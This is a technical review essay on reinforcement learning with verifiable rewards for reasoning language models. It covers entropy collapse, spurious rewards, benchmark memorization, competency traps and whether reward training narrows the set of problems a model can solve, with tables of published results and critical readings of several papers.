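Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems that could be checked automatically. The default setup had no KL penalty. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800 these figures had reached 94 and 93 percent, so the last two thirds of training added little.

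Xu and colleagues saw entropy fall similarly in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. The curve looked nearly the same whether they updated the model eight times on each batch of answers or once.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that the number of updates per batch does affect entropy. They trained the same model, and its final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate nearly three times as high for their single update, which may be why their two curves matched.

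Part of the fall in entropy comes from the training algorithm. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), clipping lowers entropy when it limits increases in a token's probability and raises entropy when it limits decreases. When Jin and colleagues removed clipping altogether, entropy ended at 0.067, which was higher than with their default clipping but less than a fifth of its value before training.

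### A formula linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula describes how accuracy and entropy move together:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

In the formula R = b − a exp(H), R is accuracy on test problems, H is average token entropy measured with natural logarithms, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.8, accuracy is 31 percent at an entropy of 0.5 and 48 percent at 0.05. As entropy approaches zero, exp(H) approaches 1 and accuracy approaches its ceiling of b − a, or 50 percent. A model at an entropy of 0.05 has therefore already made nearly all the improvement that the formula allows.

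Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three RL algorithms produced the same curve. The researchers concluded that the model trades entropy for reward and stops improving when the entropy runs out.

However, a good forecast doesn't establish a cause. Two quantities that change quickly and then level off together trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. A child learning to read makes fewer mistakes and hesitates less, so hesitation would predict mistakes well, but making the child hesitate more would not improve their reading. At low entropy the formula is close to a straight line, as one would expect if accuracy and entropy were approaching their limits at the same pace, whatever the reason.

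Cui and colleagues also found that the pressure lowering entropy was strongest on easy problems, where the model's most likely answers tend to be right. Ordinary learning would produce this pattern. They caution that the formula may not be universal, because other teams saw different patterns with different starting models or with training answers that the policy did not generate.

There is still a mechanical reason to expect learning to stall at very low entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, without entropy control, the policy's entropy limits the size of the gradient. With two options, the ordinary gradient changes the better option's logit in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is that option's probability. This factor falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to 0.0099 when p is 0.99, which makes the update about 25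 times smaller.

The factor is just as small when p is 0.01. A policy that picks the right option 99 percent of the time, and has almost nothing left to learn, has the same entropy and the same tiny gradient as a policy that is stuck picking it 1 percent of the time.

Verma reported what looks like a stuck policy in a language model trained to answer questions with a search tool. The policy's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The answers within each group became more alike and earned similar rewards, so learning stalled. Verma warns that more training makes such a stall worse.

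This evidence comes from one run, with no matched run in which only entropy differed. Verma's other runs don't show a simple relationship between entropy and learning either. A later version of the agent gained 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points on two sets of questions between training steps 500 and 750 while its entropy slowly declined. Another run maintained its entropy, but its accuracy went up and down. In four runs that failed, the number of searches per question became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell.

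### Which uncertainty disappears

Yu and colleagues separate uncertainty over success from variety among right and wrong answers. They also divide the variety among right answers into different strategies and different ways of writing out the same strategy. The model has lost a method only when it loses strategies.

Training software usually logs average token entropy, which has a simpler decomposition:

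token entropy = success rate × entropy in right answers + failure rate × entropy in wrong answers

Suppose token entropy is 0.2 in right answers and 0.4 in wrong ones. If the success rate rises from 30 to 70 percent, average entropy falls by almost a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied. This effect can't explain a fall to near zero, but some of the decline in a typical training log occurs just because the model fails less often.

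Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five variants. Two of the variants, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov from Cui and colleagues, restrain the token updates that lower entropy most. The table gives accuracy and pass@64 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, along with the share of correct strategies each model kept.

| Training objective | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B strategies kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B strategies kept |
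|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

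Higher entropy did not consistently accompany higher accuracy in these models. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its 7B model scored less than one point below GRPO's. Among the 3B models, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average over five benchmarks, 27.75 percent. KL-Cov kept more entropy and averaged 23.35 percent at 3B, but it had the best average at 7B.

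These rankings are noisy. Most of Clip-Cov's lead over GRPO in the 3B average comes from six extra problems solved across three small contests. This noise could easily obscure a weak link between entropy and accuracy, but GTPO's results are harder to reconcile with a strong one.

Wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models. Hard questions produce more wrong answers and might also produce more uncertainty, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison within questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The difference remained in all 12 models, and in 10 the confidence interval excluded equality. An engineer who keeps entropy high may therefore be preserving a lot of uncertainty in wrong answers.

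The variety of correct strategies also shrank in every trained model. Yu and colleagues measured it by the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over strategies. Two equally common strategies give an effective number of 2. If their shares shift to 67 and 33 percent, the effective number falls to 1.89, which is 94 percent of the original variety. GRPO kept roughly that much at 3B. GTPO kept 84 percent, which corresponds to a shift from an even split to about 79 and 21 percent. These models mostly came to use some strategies more often than others without dropping the rest.

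Models that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, and GTPO was lowest on both measures at both sizes. The rank correlation was 0.81 across only six models at 3B and 1.00 across only five at 7B.

The missing pass@64 figure belongs to a run that failed for another reason. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the 7B Clip-Cov model's MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent, although the paper's results table, reproduced above, lists 72.8 percent at step 3,600. The model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. The model had little left to learn from because nearly every answer failed. This was not a competency trap, which requires continued success with an inferior method.

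Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, for one pass through the data, and used a single model family. A language model judged whether the reasoning in each correct answer was valid. Their results are good evidence against using entropy to score training methods, but a single pass may be too short to show which models would have stalled.

### Changing entropy on purpose

In a broader comparison, Jin and colleagues trained 19 variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, changing the clipping, the number of updates per batch, the entropy bonus or the weight on better and worse answers. Final entropy varied by a factor of about 60, from 0.015 to 0.88, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks stayed between 42.2 and 45.7 percent, up from 20.4 percent before training.

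Across the 19 models, the published figures give a rank correlation of −0.06 between final entropy and single-attempt accuracy, and 0.72 between final entropy and pass@64. Lower entropy seems to have reduced these models' ability to find an answer in many attempts, with little effect on how often a single attempt succeeded.

The clearest contrast is between a variant trained only on answers that scored at or above their group's average and one trained only on answers at or below it. Their final entropies were 0.015 and 0.88, respectively, but their accuracies were similar, at 42.3 and 42.7 percent. Pass@64 was 67.7 percent for the low-entropy model and 73.5 percent for the other.

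In another variant, Jin and colleagues used an adjustable bonus to keep entropy near its value before training. Accuracy still rose to 45.4 percent, slightly above the 45.0 percent of ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch, so a model can improve without losing entropy. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics contest, ordinary training leveled off early but finished only about 2.5 points lower than training with the bonus.

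The runs with one, two and four updates per batch are a rough test of the prediction that faster updating leaves more models stuck with an inferior method. With more updates, test accuracy instead rose slightly, from 44.1 to 44.8 to 45.0 percent, while pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 71.3 percent. Reward on the training problems rose more than test accuracy did.

Accuracy on new problems can therefore stall while a model is still improving on its training problems. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found a similar gap when they discarded most of the detail in the weight changes every ten steps. Training reward ended much lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only marginally different, so much of the extra reward from ordinary GRPO evidently did not carry over to new problems. They did not measure entropy, so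 this kind of overfitting is a separate possible cause of a plateau.

Low entropy can even be the goal of training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model only for being certain about its next tokens, with no answer key, and reports better reasoning. This suggests that not every fall in entropy does harm. But the method could work by making a model choose answers it already favors, and those gains might run out quickly.

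Attempts to raise entropy have had mixed results. Cui and colleagues found that a well-sized entropy bonus and a KL penalty both kept entropy steady, but the bonus did not outperform their other runs and the penalty lowered accuracy. Their own methods did better, raising average accuracy from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a 7B model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for a 32B model. They found no relation between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance. The choice of which token updates to restrain may matter more than the resulting entropy.

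The strongest evidence that a fast fall in entropy can cause a plateau comes from longer runs. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on up to 400,000 samples while adjusting its entropy to follow a chosen curve. When entropy was too low, they left out answers that had scored above their group's average, and when it was too high, they left out those below it. Their most successful schedule lowered entropy linearly from roughly 0.6 to 0.2 or below.

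| Average accuracy (%) | 100,000 samples | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, ordinary GRPO | 75.2 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH500, controlled entropy | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| AIME 2025, ordinary GRPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| AIME 2025, controlled entropy | 13.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

Ordinary training had almost stopped improving after 100,000 samples, while the controlled run was still improving at 400,000. Over that period, the gap on MATH500 grew from 1.7 to 3.3 points, so shorter experiments could miss much of it. By the end, the controlled run solved about two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025.

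More entropy wasn't always better. When Li and colleagues held it at a fixed target of 0.5, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples and accuracy dropped. Clip-Cov did well for 300,000 samples, but then its entropy rose sharply and its MATH500 accuracy fell from 79.7 to 77.5 percent. The best schedule let entropy fall by more than half, but much more slowly than ordinary training does.

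This is a case of premature convergence, because the same starting model reached a better policy with the same training data. It is less clear that entropy itself made the difference. Leaving out above-average answers raises entropy, but it also makes the model learn more from its mistakes, which could help for other reasons. The benefit also depended on the algorithm. In shorter runs, the entropy control raised average accuracy by 6.3 points with GRPO but only 2.4 points with GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

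Whether the stalled GRPO model was in a competency trap depends on what the better model had learned to do. The better model may have practiced a method that the stalled model neglected, or carried out the same methods more reliably. Entropy and accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities. That would take a record of which methods each model used during training and how often each method succeeded.

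## Early habits, uninformative rewards and changed tasks

Testing for a competency trap requires knowing which methods a model learned before reward training. Most developers keep their pretraining data private, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models for *Echo Chamber*.

### One format takes over

They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognizable style. TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions written as code, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million in a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million in plain language. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tracked how often the models used each style.

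One format consistently took over, often within the first pass through the questions, and accuracy rose most at the same time. With a KL penalty ten times stronger, a 150M model kept some answers in a second format and was about as accurate on a single attempt. The winning format was not always the commonest or the best:

| Model | Winning format | Its share at the start | Most accurate at the start? |
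|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | 28% | Yes |
| 150M, eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code | About 62% | No |
| 1B, all three datasets | Plain language | Smallest of the three | No |

The 1B result is nearly the opposite of a competency trap. Plain language started out rare and less accurate than TinyGSM code, but the model came to favor it. The model also ended up more accurate than a 150M model pretrained on the same data. However, no experiment kept the 1B model writing code, so it might have done just as well with code.

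The model trained on eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 switched from a better format to a worse one, and its test accuracy fell as it did. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of RL. But the loop of success and practice doesn't explain it well. If a model chooses between two formats with fixed success rates, its average reward lies between the two rates, so the ordinary gradient always favors the better format, however rare it is. Extra practice could have raised the more common format's success rate above the other's, but then accuracy should have risen during the switch.

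Memorization may explain it better. Some of the OpenMathInstruct1 solutions were for GSM8K's training questions, which were also used for reward training. After eight passes, the model may have remembered some of the answers, so this format could have earned more reward on those questions than its accuracy on new questions would justify. A record of training reward by format would show whether it did.

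The takeover by one format also seems to depend on updates accumulating. Each round of expert iteration collects correct answers and fine-tunes the original model on them, rather than continuing from the previous round's weights. Models trained this way shifted only mildly toward one format, though they were also less accurate than models trained with PPO.

Training can strengthen habits that don't affect the answer. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM gradually came to use one kind of quotation mark for the notes in its code. Rewarding a whole answer strengthens whatever tends to appear in successful answers, whether or not it helped.

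### Superstitious learning

Levitt and March describe a similar problem in organizations. In superstitious learning, the learner has a compelling sense of learning but is wrong about which actions caused the result. This often happens when success doesn't depend on what the organization does. In very good times almost any routine works, so the organization becomes committed to whatever it happened to do early on. In very bad times nothing works, so it keeps changing routines. If its target closely follows its latest performance, it lands above or below the target almost by chance.

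Superstitious learning means reinforcing behavior that didn't cause the reward. GRPO can't do this when all the answers in a group earn a reward of 1, because it then makes no update. It can when rewards are random, because luck decides which answers beat the group's average and get reinforced.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried such rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4 percent of the MATH500 problems.

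| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

They traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. (One of the paper's tables gives the second figure as 35.0, but only 28.0 fits the overall score.) Coin-toss rewards eventually raised code use to 95.6 percent. If the success rates with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

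Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. Habits other than writing code also helped, since rewarding common wrong answers worked just as well on MATH500 when the answers also had to avoid Python.

Training on coin-toss rewards therefore strengthened the better of this model's two methods, but only by luck, because the rewards didn't depend on which method worked. Llama and OLMo2 models, which mostly lacked a useful coding habit, generally gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama benefited from them on only two kinds of task, and it almost never used code on either. Other habits can therefore matter too.

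OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2 that had already been trained on example answers, used code in 98 percent of its answers. Those answers were 21 percent accurate, compared with 40 percent for its few plain-language answers. Rewarding a boxed answer or a common wrong answer lowered the model's overall accuracy. When the model also had to avoid Python to earn the reward, its accuracy rose by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. The coding habit had persisted because the original rewards did not penalize it. This is closer to superstitious learning than to a competency trap, since plain language already worked better.

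### Bad habits under correct rewards

Rewarding correct answers gives a fairer test of whether early habits last. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, initially used code in 92.2 percent of its answers, but it moved away from code when Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers. It had been right 39.9 percent of the time with code and 61.5 percent in plain language, though only about 39 of its 500 answers were in plain language, and those may have been to easier problems. Across the rewards that changed its method, its accuracy rose by an average of 31 points, and 94 percent of the gain came from problems where it switched from code to plain language.

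So the model replaced a very common habit with a better one, which shows that frequency alone doesn't lock a method in. But this is not a full test of a competency trap, because plain language already worked better, and the model didn't have to practice it through a period of worse results first.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes closer to that test, because plain language began far behind. Under correct rewards, its code use first rose sharply from 65 percent, as the theory of competency traps predicts. Then plain-language answers improved and code use fell. By step 150, the model used code in only 47 percent of its answers. Combining the published figures for each group of problems gives the change in accuracy:

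| Method | Accuracy before training | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.9% | 74% |
| Plain language | 28.0% | 82% |

Plain language started more slowly but clearly caught up, even though early success had pushed the model toward the other method. The figures don't prove that plain language had become better, because the two methods weren't applied to the same problems. It may have caught up sooner than the equations predicted because they treat the methods' skills as separate, while the two methods share some skills, such as setting up a problem correctly.

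### Why coin tosses can raise a score

On average, coin-toss rewards should lower an answer's probability as often as they raise it. Shao and colleagues, in the February 2026 revision of their paper, attribute the gains to clipping. At the usual setting, clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability any further once it has moved by 20 percent. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For one at 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68 but the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards can therefore keep raising the probability of a token that is already likely but soon stop lowering it, so common habits get stronger.

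This explanation is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random-reward runs often improved even without clipping. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* had found that such runs could get better or worse depending on the random seed. Clipping may favor existing habits without being necessary for the gains.

A more basic criticism is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a problem set released later, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent.

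When Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. If random rewards mainly help a model recall answers, they strengthen a habit that works on an old test but not on new problems. Shao and colleagues also reported results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. There, the alternatives to correct rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

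Wu and colleagues also found that the model's starting score was too low because the test used a chat format the model had not learned. Much of the apparent gain came from adapting to this format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and concluded that most had understated how well their models did before training.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and identifies layers of the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned something would also go from wrong to right answers, so this is weak evidence that every gain came from memory.

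### The same start, different endings

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports large gains from coin-toss rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test questions can't be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues used saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a model with public training data, and repeated the same training with different random seeds.

One checkpoint began at 13.5 percent accuracy. After 500 steps of training with coin-toss rewards, four of its eight runs had reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Judging from the published average, the other four averaged between about 8 and 17 percent, roughly where they had started. Chance can therefore greatly affect the result when the reward carries no information.

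Chance can also affect the result when the reward is correct. Four runs from an earlier checkpoint began at 2.5 percent and ended between 61.5 and 90.5 percent, with a mean gain of 79.5 points. Given that mean, the three other runs must have finished above 85 percent when the lowest finished at 61.5. The lowest run might have settled on a worse method, or it might have needed more than 500 steps. Mao and colleagues don't compare the runs' methods, so the spread is evidence that chance matters but not that a run kept an inferior habit instead of learning a better one.

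In another experiment, the researchers removed the feedback loop in which a model's answers during training affect what it learns from next. They stored answers from two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, when training had moved on to more carefully selected data. They then trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same coin-toss rewards.

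| Source of the answers | Mean gain, earlier checkpoint | Mean gain, later checkpoint | Best final score, earlier | Best final score, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 | 9.5% | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 | 14.0% | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint improved more, whichever answers it was trained on. Its 16 runs also varied widely, even though the answers were fixed, so early success couldn't lead a run to collect more answers of the same kind. Large differences between runs therefore don't require March's loop. Small differences in the updates can be enough if training changes the model easily.

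A model's current score is also a poor guide to what training can achieve. Two checkpoints both started at 3.5 percent, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 percent and the other 55 percent. A developer who compared only their starting scores could easily discard the one that would improve more, much as Denrell and Le Mens's learners neglect methods that start badly. A very early checkpoint gained only 0.4 points on average, even with correct rewards, probably because it lacked basic skills.

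These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of training data order. OLMo-2 was trained on general web text first and selected material later, so its checkpoints differ in what they had learned as well as the order they had learned it in. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same examples in opposite orders.

### When the task changes

Levitt and March expected competency traps to do the most harm when better procedures arrive after an organization has become skilled at older ones. In March's 1991 simulations, an organization without newcomers also lost its knowledge as the facts kept changing. Neural networks can have trouble with change too, though not always for the same reason.

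*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) found that RL agents can rely too much on their earliest experience and fail to learn from better evidence later. Periodically resetting part of the network, while keeping its stored experience, improved the results. The agents already had useful evidence, so the problem was partly the network's ability to learn from it. The result may not carry over directly to GRPO, because these agents repeatedly reused old experience, whereas GRPO normally learns from newly sampled answers.

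Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that they gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than shallow networks. Continually resetting a small share of little-used units prevented this. The decline occurred even in image classification, where the network receives the correct label for every training example and has no neglected method to try. The decline was therefore neither a competency trap nor a hot stove effect.

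The evidence from language models is less direct. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with RL improved very little under nearly all of the rewards they tested. Wu and colleagues also saw only marginal gains in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier training may have made these models less able to change, but it may also have left them less to learn. In both studies, the new training was still on mathematics.

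Zhao and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism. After reward training on grade-school problems, their 1B models scored between 4 and 10 points higher on the much harder MATH500, so the skills they had practiced evidently helped with more than the original task. But these scores measure how well the models did on new problems without further training, not how quickly they could learn a new method.

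None of these language-model experiments changes the reward or subject partway through an RL run, so they do not test the prediction that longer training on one method slows a later switch to another. If a model were slow to switch, researchers could show it worked examples of the new method. A quick recovery would suggest that the model had only stopped trying the method. If it learned more slowly from the examples than a copy without the earlier training, it would more likely have lost plasticity.

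## Whether reward training narrows the set of problems a model can solve

Reward training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of solving each of two problems. After training, its chance is 0.9 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Its average success then depends on how many attempts it gets:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
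|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.505 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trained model is well ahead with one attempt, but the untrained model is slightly ahead with two. The trained model would still almost certainly solve the second problem in 1,024 attempts. Any claim that a model can no longer solve a problem after training is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts allowed.

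In March's model of competition, an organization that becomes more reliable can similarly become less likely to finish first, because it gives up its rare best performances. But March's organization narrows the spread of one kind of performance, while the language model has become better at one problem and worse at another.

Training on the second problem would normally have raised the model's chance of solving it, because correct answers earn a reward. That chance more likely fell because of training on other problems, since a habit that helps with most of them can carry over to one where it fails.

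Researchers usually estimate pass@k with Chen and colleagues' unbiased formula, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where c of n sampled answers are correct. With 2 correct answers among 256, the estimate is 0.23 at k = 32 and 1 at k = 256. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so a few lucky successes can noticeably change the result on a small benchmark.

### Where the base model overtakes

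Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reward-trained models with the base models they were trained from. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They tested these on six sets of problems, from GSM8K to the AIME contest, with a maximum of 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem.

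The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version. Tests in programming and visual reasoning gave similar results.

On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had missed.

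Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the base model could already produce all the reasoning that the trained model uses. They found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems. Their evidence for this claim is much weaker than their evidence that coverage fell.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss in coverage. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads out its token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's improved coverage slightly, but it stayed below the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

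A 7B model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. A network of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems, even though reward training hadn't taught it to.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can inflate coverage in mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the correct one.

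Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions themselves. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5 percent of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. So did five of the six hardest AIME problems it solved, excluding one unclear case.

But one of the two AIME solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73.

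In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object mainly that a model can guess the right answer. They therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each solution several times. By this measure, a reward-trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. On MATH500 and another contest set, the two models differed little, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

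They also argue that reward training should improve reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose 20 percent of a model's solutions to a problem are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed ones 10 percent. The average reward is 0.26, and sound solutions average 0.64 above that while flawed ones average 0.16 below. Training then makes sound reasoning more common on that problem, though the model could still get worse at others.

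The objection is strong for AIME, where accounting for it reverses the result. It is much weaker for programming, because a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Yue and colleagues still found that the base models overtook the trained ones there. Wen and colleagues also compared only one finished model with its base, and their judge can make mistakes.

### Longer training with a moving reference

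Researchers at NVIDIA suggested a different explanation in *ProRL* (2025), which is that earlier experiments might have been too short and too focused on mathematics for real exploration. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on more kinds of tasks. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

Resetting the reference policy between stages lets the model move far from its starting point, even though the penalty limits how far it moves in each stage. With a penalty strength of 0.25 and a reward gap of 1, the optimal policy in each stage multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by about 55. A right answer that starts at odds of 1 to 100,000 would reach about 1 to 1,800 after the first stage, 1 to 34 after the second, and better than even after the third. This assumes that every stage reaches its optimum,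 which can't happen if the model never samples the right answer.

ProRL's developers reported that it solved puzzles on which the base model did poorly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, then compared ProRL and other trained models with their base models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. They counted the problems that only the trained model solved and those that only the base model solved:

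| Trained model | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork 7B | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 14B | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 83 | 104 |

Even two tests of the same model would show some gains and losses, because each would miss different rare successes, but the two counts would tend to be similar. Chance could easily produce a split of 16 to 23, but not one of 48 to 175. ProRL's base model had already solved three quarters of the problems, so there was more room for losses than for gains, but coverage still fell by 127 problems after training.

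The new abilities reported for ProRL appear on some tasks. The trained model kept its lead over the base model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a hard graph-coloring task, it solved 96 percent of problems in one attempt, compared with the base model's 12 percent, though both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, it solved 28 percent in one attempt, compared with the base model's 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30 percent and the base model solved 40 percent.

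ProRL also shows that a model can keep its token entropy and still lose coverage. In mathematics, the model's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but its final answers became more alike, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66.

### Tasks the base model never completes

The clearest test of whether training can teach something new is a task on which the base model always fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) created one with an invented programming language for factories that sort robots by the colors on their tapes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 12,800 attempts (128 at each of 100 test problems), so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below about 1 in 4,000.

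Ordinary GRPO made no progress because it can't learn from a group of answers that all fail. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. On its own, this reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test.

The next stage of training started from the partly trained model and rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs succeeded. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole test set. A researcher who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

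This is strong evidence that reward training can make a model able to do something it practically could not do before. The training also resembles Levinthal and March's account of how to break a success trap. Partial credit let the model score well without solving the problem, and raising the target once it had some skill led it to improve further. On separate programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder and recombined versions of what they had practiced, but they struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

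### Combining skills

A model might also gain new abilities by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* using invented functions that transform text, and concluded that reward training can teach a model to chain functions it already knows. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also found that, on similar tasks, reward training after training on worked examples improved performance on chains of different lengths.

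*OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer in mathematics. Reward training improved single skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. For example, training did not improve performance on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials.

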